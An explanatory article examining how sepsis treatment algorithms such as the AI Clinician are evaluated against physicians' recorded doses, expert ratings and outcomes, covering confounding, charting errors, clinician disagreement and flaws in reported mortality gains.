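# Comparing machine-recommended treatments with physicians' decisions in intensive care: what the comparison can and cannot show

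## What is being compared when a machine's dose is set against a physician's?

Intensive care units keep detailed records of each patient, including drug rates, fluid volumes, blood results and vital signs. Over the past decade, researchers have trained algorithms on these records to propose treatments, most often doses of intravenous fluid and blood-pressure drugs for people with sepsis. They have usually judged a proposed dose by comparing it with the dose a physician gave, the dose a panel of physicians prefers, or the dose a physician gives after seeing the machine's figure. These comparisons answer different questions, and none of them uses a dose known to be correct as its reference.

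### Sepsis, and why nobody knows the right dose

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's faulty response to an infection. Under the current definition, Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis when an infection raises the SOFA score, a scale of organ failure, by two or more points. A March 2026 review, *Liberal Versus Restrictive Fluid Therapy in the Early Management of Sepsis*, reports that 17 to 26% of patients with sepsis die in hospital, as do about 45% of those with septic shock, in which the circulation is failing.

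Blood pressure falls in sepsis because the vessels widen, the heart muscle weakens and fluid leaks into the tissues, according to *Restrictive Versus Liberal Fluid Strategy for Initial Resuscitation in Sepsis*. Intravenous fluid refills the circulation. A vasopressor, usually noradrenaline (norepinephrine), raises the pressure by narrowing the vessels. Each treatment can partly replace the other, so a physician treating low blood pressure decides how to balance the two as well as how much of each to give.

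Physicians reassess and adjust that choice many times, because the effect of giving fluid changes. *Precision fluid therapy in sepsis* (Araghi, 2026) describes fluid as a short-acting drug with lasting side effects. In patients whose circulation improved after a fluid challenge, most of the benefit had gone within an hour, while fluid that has leaked out of the blood vessels continues to burden the lungs and kidneys. At any given moment, more fluid would not make the heart pump more blood in roughly half of unstable intensive care patients. A volume that rescues someone in the first hour may harm the same person two days later.

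Guidelines help with the first few hours of treatment but offer less guidance after that. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), an international guideline project, suggests at least 30 mL of salt solution per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, or 2.1 litres for a 70 kg patient, but rates the certainty of the evidence as low. Araghi points out that the European intensive care society gives the same 30 mL/kg as an upper limit. For patients whose tissues still lack blood flow after the initial dose, the campaign accepts either a liberal or a restrictive fluid strategy, depending on the patient. Its blood pressure target is firmer, a mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg, though it suggests 60 to 65 mmHg for patients aged 65 or over.

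Large trials have not settled how much fluid to give. In CLASSIC, a European trial with 1,554 patients in septic shock, 42.3% died within 90 days under restricted fluids and 42.1% under standard care. In CLOVERS, an American trial with 1,563 patients, the figures were 14.0% for restricted fluids with early vasopressors and 14.9% for liberal fluids. Araghi cautions that almost every patient in these trials, and in a similar Australasian one from 2026, had already received substantial fluid before joining, and that each trial compared two fixed strategies, so none tested whether fitting the volume to the individual does better than both. Similar average death rates are compatible with some patients needing more fluid and others less, but they don't show which patients need which.

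### From a chart to a pair of doses

Researchers hoped that records of many thousands of patients might contain the answer. The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which a team at Imperial College London and its American collaborators presented in 2018. Later researchers adopted much of its set-up. The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, a method that learns a policy by maximising a numerical reward over a sequence of decisions. A policy is a rule that assigns a treatment, or a probability for each possible treatment, to every patient state.

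The team built the system from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital, holding back a fifth for checking, and then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American units. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's stay, around the onset of sepsis, into four-hour windows. For each window they collected 48 variables, such as age, heart rate, blood results and urine output, averaging or adding up repeated measurements. A clustering program then sorted the windows into 750 groups with similar values. Each group is a "state", and the algorithm treats all patients in the same state as identical.

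The team simplified treatment in a similar way, sorting the total fluid and the highest vasopressor rate in each window into five levels each, one for no dose and four for bands of rising dose. Together these give 25 possible actions. The team assigned a reward only at the end of the record, plus 100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and minus 100 if not.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, who built the system, replied to their critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They conceded that the four-hour window is "quite coarse" but defended it as a first trade-off between the data available and the ability to follow sudden changes. Six years later, Sun and Tang found in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* that most sepsis studies still used it.

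With states, actions and rewards in place, the algorithm needs an account of what tends to follow what. The team counted how often patients in state s who received action a turned up next in state s′, and turned the counts into probabilities T(s′ | s, a). They threw out transitions seen fewer than five times, which kept the system to treatments that physicians had used reasonably often. The value of an action is then

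Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γ V(s′)], summed over all possible next states s′.

R is the reward on arriving in the next state, which is zero until the end. V(s′) is the value of that next state if the best action is taken there and in every later window, and γ, set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. The program starts with arbitrary choices, calculates their values, switches each state to its highest-valued action, and repeats until the choices stop changing. The action then assigned to each state is the machine's recommendation.

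A hypothetical 58-year-old woman weighing 70 kg has pneumonia and septic shock, and has already received her first 30 mL/kg of fluid. Between 12:00 and 16:00 her mean arterial pressure averages 61 mmHg. At 12:20 a physician orders 500 mL of fluid on top of a drip running at 50 mL an hour, and at 13:30 a nurse starts noradrenaline, which reaches 0.06 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Her recorded dose, the treatment shown in the record for these four hours, is 700 mL of fluid and 0.06 of noradrenaline. On the AI Clinician's scale, this is the highest fluid level (above 530 mL) and the lowest nonzero vasopressor level (up to 0.08).

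The clustering program places her in, say, state 412. The recommended dose is the treatment that the algorithm proposes for the same patient and window. Here it is the middle fluid level (50 to 180 mL) with the middle vasopressor level (0.08 to 0.22). The system reports the median of each band, so the screen might show 110 mL and 0.14. On average, the AI Clinician also recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than physicians gave.

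Suppose the model gives her recommended dose a value of 71 and her recorded dose a value of 53. If her record runs for twelve more windows, survival is worth 100 × 0.99¹², or about 89, and death is worth about −89. A value of 71 then corresponds to a 90% chance of survival and 53 to an 80% chance. The ten-point difference is a prediction from other patients' records. She received 700 mL and 0.06, so nobody observed what the recommended 110 mL and 0.14 would have done to her.

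The physicians are also represented by a statistic, called the clinician policy. It estimates how often the physicians in the training records, taken together, chose each treatment in each state. If the records hold 260 windows in state 412, and patients received the woman's combination of levels in 39 of them, the policy gives that combination a probability of 15%. That figure may reflect one hospital's habit or many separate judgments. Komorowski and colleagues reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of past decisions matched the machine's choice. They offered this as evidence of safety, since the system avoids treatments that almost nobody gives. In the other 237 states, physicians had chosen the recommended treatment at most 5% of the time.

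The recommended treatment can change substantially with the choice of states. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained a similar system with 100 states on sepsis records from the same Boston hospital, then repeated the process with different random starting points for the clustering. Recommendations from the new runs matched those from the first only 26% of the time. With 200 states instead of 100, agreement with the first run fell to 14%. The machine's dose for the woman in state 412 therefore depends partly on how a program happened to draw that state's boundaries.

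### What the two doses can be scored against

The predicted gap of ten points would be meaningful only if the patients used to calculate the two figures were equally ill. Confounding is the distortion that arises when a factor such as severity of illness affects both the treatment chosen and the outcome. Gottesman and colleagues give the standard example, in which sicker patients get more aggressive treatment and also die more often, so an analysis that ignores severity can make a helpful treatment look harmful. They add that no statistical test can confirm that a dataset contains every such factor, so someone who knows the disease has to argue that it does.

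The September 2026 review *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* examined whether to start vasopressors before the initial fluid is complete. Two large randomised trials found that this made no difference to survival in unselected patients. The observational studies had conflicting results, which the review attributes mainly to confounding by severity and inconsistent definitions of "early". An algorithm that learns vasopressor doses from hospital records relies on the same kind of observational evidence.

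A study's reference standard is whatever it scores a recommendation against, and the choice of standard changes the verdict on the 110 mL and 0.14 recommended for the woman. If the standard is the recorded dose, the recommendation is wrong on both drugs. Under the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's guideline it is probably acceptable, but so is the recorded dose, because the guideline leaves the fluid strategy open after the first 30 mL/kg. A panel of specialists might disagree. Her own outcome doesn't settle the question either, because if she survives, it will be on the recorded 700 mL and 0.06, and the recommended dose will remain untested. In a field with an agreed best treatment, these standards would mostly give the same verdict.

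### Where the physician stands

"Compared with physicians" can describe at least four arrangements, depending on what the physicians were doing at the time.

| Physician's role | What the physician does | Question the comparison can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the recorded dose | Treats the patient, with no algorithm involved | How far, and for which patients, does the machine depart from past practice? |
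| Starting point for the algorithm | Chooses a dose or a range, which the algorithm then adjusts or stays within | How much does the machine change, and do the records favour the change? |
| Judge of the output | Rates proposed doses for a case without treating the patient | Do experienced colleagues find the dose reasonable? |
| Decision-maker who sees the advice | Treats the patient with the recommendation in view | Does the advice alter what patients receive and, in a trial, how they fare? |

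A single study can mix these. In the AI Clinician, past physicians supplied the recorded doses and, through the rule about rare transitions, also limited the doses the machine could choose. Errors arise when someone uses evidence from one row to answer a question from another. For example, a specialist who reads the woman's chart the next day can say that 110 mL looks like too little, but not whether she would have survived on it or whether the physician on duty would have followed such advice at half past one with her blood pressure falling.

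The phrase "human in the loop" blurs the same distinctions. Strictly, it means that a person must accept or reject each dose before the patient receives it. The opposite is closed-loop control, in which a machine reads the blood pressure and adjusts the infusion itself. Several research groups have built such systems for fluids and vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" for closed-loop use and that they had always meant it to support physicians' decisions. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls for "clinician-in-the-loop oversight" and for AI that adds to clinical judgment without replacing it.

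People also use the phrase more loosely, for systems that learn from physicians' choices or that physicians review during development. Those physicians may improve the system, but they are not at the bedside when it proposes a dangerous dose. Only the decision-maker in the last row of the table can stop that dose from reaching a patient, and only if they recognise that it is dangerous.

Very little of the published evidence comes from that last row. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 studies from 2016 to 2026 that had trained reinforcement learning systems on past health records. Researchers evaluated the result on historical data alone in 45 of the studies and in a simulated environment in two, so in those 47 no physician treated a real patient with the machine's recommendation in view. The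 other three ran a prospective trial in people. The review covers all of healthcare, including insulin and chemotherapy, not only sepsis. Nguyen and colleagues looked at fluid treatment in sepsis and also found mostly retrospective work. A December 2025 overview of 34 systematic reviews, *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, found limited prospective testing across the specialty and nothing in those reviews to support routine use of regulated decision support.

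## Does the recorded decision show what the patient should have received?

Most of that retrospective research relies on the recorded dose in some way, so it matters what a recorded dose is evidence of. A reader could take the entry for the woman with pneumonia, 700 mL of fluid with noradrenaline at 0.06, to support any of three claims:

- She received this treatment.
- Competent physicians would endorse it for her.
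- No other available treatment gave her a better expected outcome.

None of these claims guarantees the next. A patient can receive a dose that no competent physician would defend, for example because someone mistyped a pump rate. Physicians in intensive care have also agreed, more than once, on a treatment that killed more patients than the alternative.

Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, puts the gap between copying physicians and treating patients well into two formulas. X stands for the patient's characteristics, T for the treatment, and U for utility, meaning how good the result is for that patient with side effects included. The best policy π* is the one with the highest expected utility if physicians actually followed it:

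π* = argmax over π of E_π[U(T, X)].

An algorithm that imitates physicians solves a different problem:

π̂ = argmin over π of KL(π, π₀).

Here π₀ is the policy that physicians followed in the data. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they match. The imitation formula does not include utility. If physicians treated patients like the woman mainly with fluid 60% of the time and mainly with noradrenaline 40% of the time, a perfect imitator would do the same, whether a tenth of those patients died or half of them. Weisenthal concludes that imitation fails when the medical community doesn't know how to treat a disease, but grants that departing from standard practice also causes problems. The AI Clinician maximises survival rather than imitating physicians, but anyone who marks its recommendation wrong because it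 differs from the recorded dose is applying the imitation standard.

### From the bedside to the chart

The chart may also be wrong about whether the patient received the dose. *Learning from the Unseen* (Bian, Zhou and Cui, 2026) lists late charting, documentation mistakes and differences between what a physician ordered and what the patient got. Such errors tend to make real differences look smaller. Suppose fluid lowers the death rate in some group from 40% to 30%, half the patients get it, and one chart entry in five is wrong. Patients charted as receiving fluid then die at a rate of 32% and the others at 38%, so a benefit of ten percentage points looks like six.

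Bian and colleagues try to correct for misrecorded treatments by using the patient's next set of readings. If the chart shows no fluid, but the readings then change as they usually do after fluid, the method gives more weight to the possibility that someone gave it. In simulated data with 5 to 30% of treatments misrecorded, five standard methods that did not correct for recording errors gave biased results, while the results of the corrected method stayed close to the true values.

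The team then used 500 stays in MIMIC-III, the Boston database used to build the AI Clinician, to compare three simple rules: always give fluid, never give it, or give it when the SOFA score is 3 or more. The results are discounted totals of future SOFA points, so lower is better. A standard method gave 66.3, 67.2 and 66.9, which are too close to tell apart. The correction gave 62.1, 68.6 and 65.9, making always giving fluid clearly the best rule. Nobody knows which of the real entries were wrong, so these results can't confirm the correction, but they show that conclusions can depend heavily on whether the chart is assumed to be accurate. The method also assumes that, for patients in the same recorded state who truly received the same treatment, charting errors are unrelated to what happens next. That could fail if, for example, a nurse charts late because the patient is deteriorating in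 ways the data don't capture.

Sometimes researchers have to reconstruct the treatment from other data. In *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO* (2026), which concerns children on a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, the raw data held no explicit times for interventions, so the researchers inferred them from changes in the readings. If arterial oxygen rose from 50 to 100 mmHg, they assumed that a clinician had acted to raise it. This method could count a child who improved without help as treated, and could also miss an intervention that had no effect.

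Time windows also hide the order of decisions. The woman received 500 mL of fluid at 12:20 and noradrenaline 70 minutes later, perhaps because the fluid had barely changed her pressure. Processing combines these steps into a single choice of 700 mL of fluid and noradrenaline at 0.06. Her average pressure of 61 mmHg mixes readings from before and after treatment, so the state that supposedly prompted the choice already reflects some of its effects.

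### Reasons the chart leaves out

A record can give the dose accurately and still omit the reason for it. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes this as the core problem of learning from acute-care records, where the sickest patients get different treatments and the data only partly capture why. A physician may notice mottled skin, laboured breathing or new confusion and chart none of it. *Deep Learning for Identification of Acute Illness and Facial Cues of Illness* describes how clinicians combine facial and bodily cues into a quick overall judgment, whereas the usual risk scores use vital signs and laboratory values.

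Physicians sometimes choose a dose for reasons that have little to do with physiology. Suppose the family of an 84-year-old man agrees with his physicians that he would not want prolonged life support, and that they will not raise his noradrenaline any further. He dies two days later. If the agreement is recorded only in a free-text note and the algorithm uses only numerical data, his death makes the low dose look worse than higher ones. The AI Clinician's reward would also be the wrong measure for him because it depends only on survival. Weisenthal argues more generally that patients value outcomes and side effects differently, so even perfect predictions of survival would not identify the best treatment for everyone.

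Supplies and local rules also shape the record. A hospital that runs short of saline gives less of it, and the smaller volumes look like clinical judgment in the data. When a unit's protocol starts noradrenaline at a fixed blood pressure, hundreds of matching entries reflect one committee's decision. An algorithm trained on such records therefore learns partly from administrative decisions. *Medical world models* (2026) identifies institutional practice as a source of confounding alongside the behaviour of individual physicians. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) report that 38% of orders for lactate, a blood test for poor circulation, among patients with sepsis at the University of Michigan's hospital came from an order set, a ready-made bundle that a clinician selects as a whole. They also note that SEP-1, an American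 quality measure, gives hospitals a reason to treat possible sepsis early.

### Survival does not vindicate a dose

A single patient's outcome reveals little about whether a decision was right, so we can't judge each decision by its outcome and ignore the reasons for it. A trial of ventilator settings illustrates this. Physicians traditionally set ventilators to deliver 10 to 15 mL of air per kilogram of body weight with each breath. *Ventilation with lower tidal volumes as compared with traditional tidal volumes* (2000) reports a randomised comparison of 12 mL and 6 mL per kilogram in 861 patients with acute lung injury. The investigators stopped the trial early because 39.8% of patients died with the larger breaths, compared with 31.0% with the smaller ones.

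About 60% of the patients on the worse treatment therefore survived, and nearly a third of those on the better treatment died. If a patient had an even chance of receiving either treatment, learning that the patient survived raises the probability that they received the better one from 50% to 53%, while learning that they died raises the probability that they received the worse one to 56%. The difference in death rates between these treatments is large by the standards of the sepsis trials, where the two groups' death rates were less than a percentage point apart.

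If 700 mL gave the woman an 80% chance of survival and 110 mL would have given her 90%, the physician chose the worse option, but she will most likely live anyway. If the chances were reversed, the physician chose the better option, but she could still die. Whether the decision was right depends on her chances under each option at the time, and her outcome alone can't establish those chances.

Long treatment courses make the inference even weaker, because a 72-hour record contains up to 18 four-hour windows but only one final outcome. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) criticises methods that rank a patient's whole course by its result and then apply that rank to every decision in it. Most decisions come at stable moments when any reasonable choice would lead to a similar outcome, and only a few make a large difference. A survivor's record can easily include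 a bad decision that did no lasting damage. Reinforcement learning is less crude because it compares many patients who passed through the same state, but confounding can still bias its results.

### Eleven consultants, sixty patients

If outcomes can't show whether a recorded dose was right, other physicians' judgments might, depending on how far physicians agree with one another. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) studied this agreement in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, with eleven intensive care consultants (senior specialists) at one Glasgow hospital. Each consultant independently reviewed the same 60 hourly records, drawn at random from about 80,000, and graded how ill the patient was on a scale from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). Each record gave the doses of adrenaline and noradrenaline,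 mean arterial pressure, heart rate, the oxygen supplied and the oxygen saturation of the blood.

Sylolypavan and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen's κ compares two raters, and Fleiss' κ handles more. Fleiss' κ was 0.383 for the internal validation on the Glasgow records, which is conventionally called "fair" agreement. One consultant put two of the 60 patients in the middle category, C, and six in E, while another put 22 in C and one in E.

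These two consultants seem to have applied steady but different rules rather than rated carelessly. When the team trained a separate model to reproduce each consultant's ratings, these two sets were among the easiest to learn. The models also relied on different evidence. For a grade of A, for example, one consultant's model depended most on the noradrenaline dose and another's on the oxygen supplied.

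The team then ran all eleven models on 2,600 hourly records from a hospital in Bern, half from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive and half from the last hour before a death. Cohen's κ between pairs of models ranged from −0.01 to 0.48 and averaged 0.255. If chance produced 30% agreement, a κ of 0.255 would mean that two models gave the same grade about 48% of the time. The models agreed more on patients who died (Fleiss' κ 0.267) than on those about to leave (0.174). A hospital would have had a noticeably different model if it had asked a different consultant to label its training data.

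These figures probably overstate how much the consultants would differ at a bedside. They saw only six numbers from a single hour, and could not see the patient or how the readings changed over time. With five hours of readings combined and more lenient cut-offs, Fleiss' κ rose to 0.579 for the patients who died but reached only 0.294 for those discharged. Sixty cases are also few for training a model, so some of the disagreement in Bern may be statistical noise. No consultant rated the same case twice, so it is unknown how often each would have given a different rating the second time.

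The consultants graded severity and did not choose doses. But a physician's view of how ill a patient is directly affects the dose, and experiments with vignettes and simulated patients have also found wide variation in doses. Sylolypavan and colleagues cite similar figures from neighbouring fields, with a κ of 0.38 among specialists reading brain-wave recordings from intensive care and 0.34 among pathologists classifying breast lesions. Competent physicians may therefore endorse quite different doses for the same patient.

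### When physicians agreed and were wrong

Agreement between physicians would not show what the patient should have received either. Large ventilator breaths were the traditional setting, and a panel of specialists in the 1990s could have reviewed a chart showing 12 mL per kilogram without objecting. In the trial, that setting led to about one extra death for every eleven patients who received it.

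Blood sugar control is a harder example because physicians had trial evidence for a treatment that a larger trial later linked to more deaths. In 2001 a trial in Leuven, Belgium, found that surgical intensive care patients died less often when insulin kept their glucose between 80 and 110 mg/dL. According to NEJM Journal Watch, critical care organisations then pushed hard for early adoption in both surgical and medical units. The larger NICE-SUGAR trial, published as *Intensive versus conventional glucose control in critically ill patients* (2009), randomised 6,104 patients to either a similarly tight target or a limit of 180 mg/dL. Within 90 days, 27.5% of the tightly controlled patients had died, compared with 24.9% of the others. Severe low blood sugar, which can itself be dangerous, occurred in 6.8% of the tightly controlled patients and 0.5% of the others.

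The difference is about one extra death for every 38 patients. No physician could notice it from experience, since more than 70% of patients survived under either target.

Physicians were slow to change their practice in response to the trials. Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control*, followed 353,464 patients in 113 American intensive care units from 2001 to 2012. Before the Leuven trial, 17.2% of admissions had glucose in the tight range. The share then rose by a relative 1.7% per quarter, and it did not fall after NICE-SUGAR. Episodes of low blood sugar did drop immediately after NICE-SUGAR, by about a fifth, so some physicians may have become more cautious without giving up the target. The measure is rough because Niven and colleagues classified patients by their most extreme reading on the first day, and some will have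 been in the tight range without anyone aiming for it.

MIMIC-III covers the same years, 2001 to 2012. An algorithm that learned glucose control by imitating American records from that period would have learned a practice that a large trial found harmful, partly from patients treated after the trial was published. No comparable evidence shows that today's doses of fluid and noradrenaline are wrong, but the glucose example means we can't assume that a common and respected practice is close to the best one.

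### One "clinician" made from many

Studies of sepsis algorithms usually compare the machine with a single policy pooled from many clinicians rather than with a particular physician. *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) suggests that recorded decisions may instead be a mixture of "practice phenotypes". These are recurring patterns in how clinicians gather information, interpret it and choose treatment, and different patterns can each be defensible.

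Averaging the decisions of physicians who treat similar patients differently can produce a treatment that none of them gave. Say half the physicians treat patients in state 412 with 700 mL and noradrenaline at 0.06, and the other half with 110 mL and 0.20. The average is 405 mL and 0.13, which none of them gave and perhaps none would defend. Keeping the probability of each treatment avoids this problem within a single window, but not across successive windows. Suppose half the physicians always give extra fluid in one window and raise noradrenaline in the next, while the other half do the reverse. Every patient gets each treatment once. If the description of the state omits the earlier choice, the pooled policy that represents these physicians in the comparison would pick each treatment with a probability of one half in each window. It would therefore give a quarter of patients extra fluid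 twice and another quarter two increases in noradrenaline, although none of the physicians treat patients in either of these ways.

Pooling different physicians' decisions also makes an apparent weakness in their practice hard to interpret. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) split patients into those with a SOFA score below 8 and those with 8 or more. Physicians' doses clustered at the low end in both groups, while the learned policy varied its doses more with severity. Physicians may have been slow to escalate, but the pooled pattern would also look flatter than any individual's if each physician escalated sharply at a different point.

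Sorting the records by physician would help only a little. A consultant on the ward with the sickest patients gives higher doses simply because those patients are sicker. The colon cancer paper also makes the point that a physician's identity does not establish a style of practice. Researchers would need to compare how physicians treat similar patients, but the missing bedside details make it hard to tell which patients are similar.

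A reasonable argument for pooling physicians' judgments is that individual errors cancel out. Sylolypavan and colleagues tested a version of this by training a model on the majority vote of all eleven consultants. They scored it on the Bern patients with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The full majority vote scored 0.254, while a vote restricted to the consultants whose ratings were easiest to learn scored 0.438, better than nearly all the individual models. Pooling may therefore help if each person pooled is consistent. However, the models predicted whether a patient would leave intensive care or die within the hour, and the study has no similar result for doses.

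### What the physician may have known

Even with all these defects, the recorded decision may reflect information that the model lacks. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes treating a clinician's departure from the learned policy as such information. According to the paper, much of the research on treatment algorithms instead counts the departure as the clinician's error. If the paper's view is applied here, the gap between the woman's recorded 700 mL and the recommended 110 mL might mean that her physician had seen something that was missing from the model's data.

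Physicians seem to notice things that are missing from the data. In *Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis* (2024), 59 emergency physicians rated the likelihood of sepsis from 0 to 100 in critically ill patients who had arrived 15 minutes earlier. Of 2,484 encounters, 275 ended with a sepsis diagnosis at discharge. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without; guessing would give 0.5. The physicians' ratings had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.84 for a machine-learning model using the data available at that point and 0.66 to 0.67 for standard scores including SOFA. The physicians' advantage may be somewhat inflated, because an early suspicion of sepsis could influence which tests a patient gets and what diagnosis a colleague later records.

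Kamran and colleagues found signs of the same knowledge in the record. They examined the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial tool that recalculates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 20 minutes. Across 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis, its AUC was 0.87 when the researchers counted every prediction up to discharge, but 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The AUC fell to 0.47, no better than chance, when they also excluded predictions made after a clinician had first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had placed such an order before the patient met the criteria.

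In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, says she suspects that some of the tool's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". For example, the tool's inputs include antibiotics, and a physician who orders them is usually already worried.

Part of the Epic tool's 0.15 drop in AUC arises because less information is available early in a stay. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Timing might therefore account for about 0.09 of the Epic tool's drop, and dependence on clinicians' orders is a plausible cause of the rest.

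The Epic tool predicts sepsis and recommends no doses, but the finding matters for dosing algorithms too. A physician's order can be evidence about the patient before the measurements change, so replacing it with an algorithm's recommendation may discard information. Dosing algorithms also often include earlier treatments in their description of the patient, so some of their apparent skill may come from the decisions of the physicians they are supposed to improve on. Leaving information out of that description can harm patients. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026), on hepatitis C treatment, warns that if the data omit contraindications, a supposedly optimal allocation could leave patients worse off than existing practice does.

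It is harder to say how much unrecorded knowledge goes into sepsis doses. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, trained models on hourly data from 33,779 intensive care patients. The models predicted physicians' doses poorly from the recorded state, and fluids were harder to predict than vasopressors. Something outside the data influenced the doses, whether bedside findings, personal habit or chance.

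Park and colleagues also tested whether knowing the doses improved forecasts of how ill patients would be 6, 12 or 18 hours later. The doses barely helped, and giving the models shuffled doses from other patients made little difference. If physicians were acting on important private knowledge about who was about to deteriorate, the doses should have improved the forecasts, much as clinicians' orders appear to have helped the Epic tool. The result is therefore some evidence against the idea that unexplained doses mostly reflect such knowledge. It fits better with a range of doses working about equally well, which Park and colleagues think likely.

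But if physicians give more to the patients they expect to worsen, and the treatment works, the two effects could also cancel, leaving those patients with outcomes similar to everyone else's. Park and colleagues add that their models may not have used the dose information well. To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers would have to ask physicians for their reasons when they choose a dose, or assign doses at random.

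## What happens when the algorithm starts from the physician's own dose?

An algorithm can start from the physician's dose and change it only within limits, rather than replace it and lose whatever information it carries. Gupta, Lash and Nachimuthu (2020), in *Optimal Sepsis Patient Treatment using Human-in-the-loop Artificial Intelligence*, built an early system of this kind for intravenous fluids and reported that it could reduce mortality by 22%. Their evaluation can't support that figure, and some of its problems recur in more recent work.

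### A predictor, an optimiser and a budget

The method is inverse classification. It takes a classifier trained to predict an outcome from a patient's characteristics and searches for the change in those characteristics that most improves the predicted outcome.

Gupta and colleagues used data from 1,122 hospital visits by adults with sepsis in MIMIC-III, of which 244 ended in death. They sorted the variables by whether a physician can change them. Age and sex are fixed. A physician directly controls the amounts of five fluids: normal saline, lactated Ringer's (a salt solution that also contains lactate), and the sugar dextrose in water (D5W), in half-strength saline (D5HNS), and in lactated Ringer's (D5LR). The other 20 variables are vital signs and laboratory values, which a physician can change only indirectly, through the fluids.

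The system contains two small neural networks. The first, f, predicts the probability of death from all of these variables. The second, H, estimates the 20 vital signs and laboratory values from age, sex and fluids. An optimiser then looks for new fluid amounts d′ that solve

minimise f(u, H(u, d′), d′), subject to Σ |d′ᵢ − dᵢ| ≤ b and 0 ≤ d′ᵢ ≤ 1.

Here u stands for age and sex, and d for the physician's fluid amounts. Each fluid amount is scaled from 0, the smallest in the data, to 1, the largest. The budget b caps the total change across all five fluids, counting increases and decreases alike. The program repeatedly makes the small change that lowers predicted risk fastest. If a change breaks a limit, the program moves back to the nearest permitted amounts before continuing.

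Suppose a physician gave scaled amounts of 0.50 of saline, 0.20 of lactated Ringer's and 0.10 of D5W, and the limit b is 0.3. The optimiser can propose 0.35, 0.15 and 0.20, because the changes of 0.15, 0.05 and 0.10 add up to 0.3. Adding any D5LR as well would exceed the limit. If the largest amounts in the data were 4,000 mL of saline, 3,000 mL of lactated Ringer's and 1,000 mL of D5W, the proposal would remove 600 mL of saline and 150 mL of lactated Ringer's and add 100 mL of D5W.

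The budget therefore allows different changes in volume for different fluids. In this example, 0.1 of the budget allows a change of 400 mL in saline but only 100 mL in D5W. At b = 1, the largest value that Gupta and colleagues tested, the optimiser could raise one fluid from zero to the highest amount in the data. They suggested setting b for each physician before using the system, with a smaller budget for more experienced physicians.

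### Where the 22% comes from

Gupta and colleagues held out a tenth of the visits, about 112, for testing. Average predicted mortality was 0.46 with the physicians' fluids unchanged, 0.44 with a budget of 0.3, 0.40 with 0.7 and 0.37 with 1. The drop from 0.46 to 0.37 is a relative reduction of just under 20%, so the reported 22% is presumably the average of each patient's own reduction. Gupta and colleagues also describe the result as a 22% improvement in survival, but average predicted survival rose from 0.54 to 0.63, which is about 17%.

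The improvement was measured with the same network whose predicted mortality the optimiser minimised. The optimiser can always leave the fluids unchanged, so if it works properly, predicted mortality can only fall or stay the same. Suppose none of the five fluids affected survival. Among the roughly 900 visits in the training data, some fluids would still look slightly helpful by chance and others slightly harmful. The optimiser would shift patients towards the fluids that looked helpful, and predicted deaths would fall even though no patient's actual chance of survival had changed.

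Testing on separate visits doesn't solve this problem. The patients in the test set never received the altered fluid amounts, and the score didn't depend on whether they lived or died. A stricter test would score those amounts with a second network trained on different patients. This would expose improvements that came from chance, but not confounding, which would affect both networks.

The predicted probabilities are also too high. Before optimisation they averaged 0.46, roughly double the true death rate of about a fifth. Even after optimisation, predicted mortality was 0.37, well above the death rate of patients on the fluids their physicians gave. A network can still rank patients well when its probabilities are too high, and f had an AUC of 0.88 on the patients used to select it. But because the probabilities are too high, a drop of nine points does not mean nine fewer deaths per 100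 patients.

That AUC is hard to interpret because Gupta and colleagues averaged each variable over the whole visit. If a patient's systolic blood pressure is 110 mmHg for two days and 60 on the third, when he dies, his average is 93. The network can then detect his death partly from readings taken while he was dying. The averages also mix readings from before and after treatment, as four-hour windows do, but over the whole stay. On the first morning, a physician couldn't use the network as tested, because the averages can't be calculated until the visit is over.

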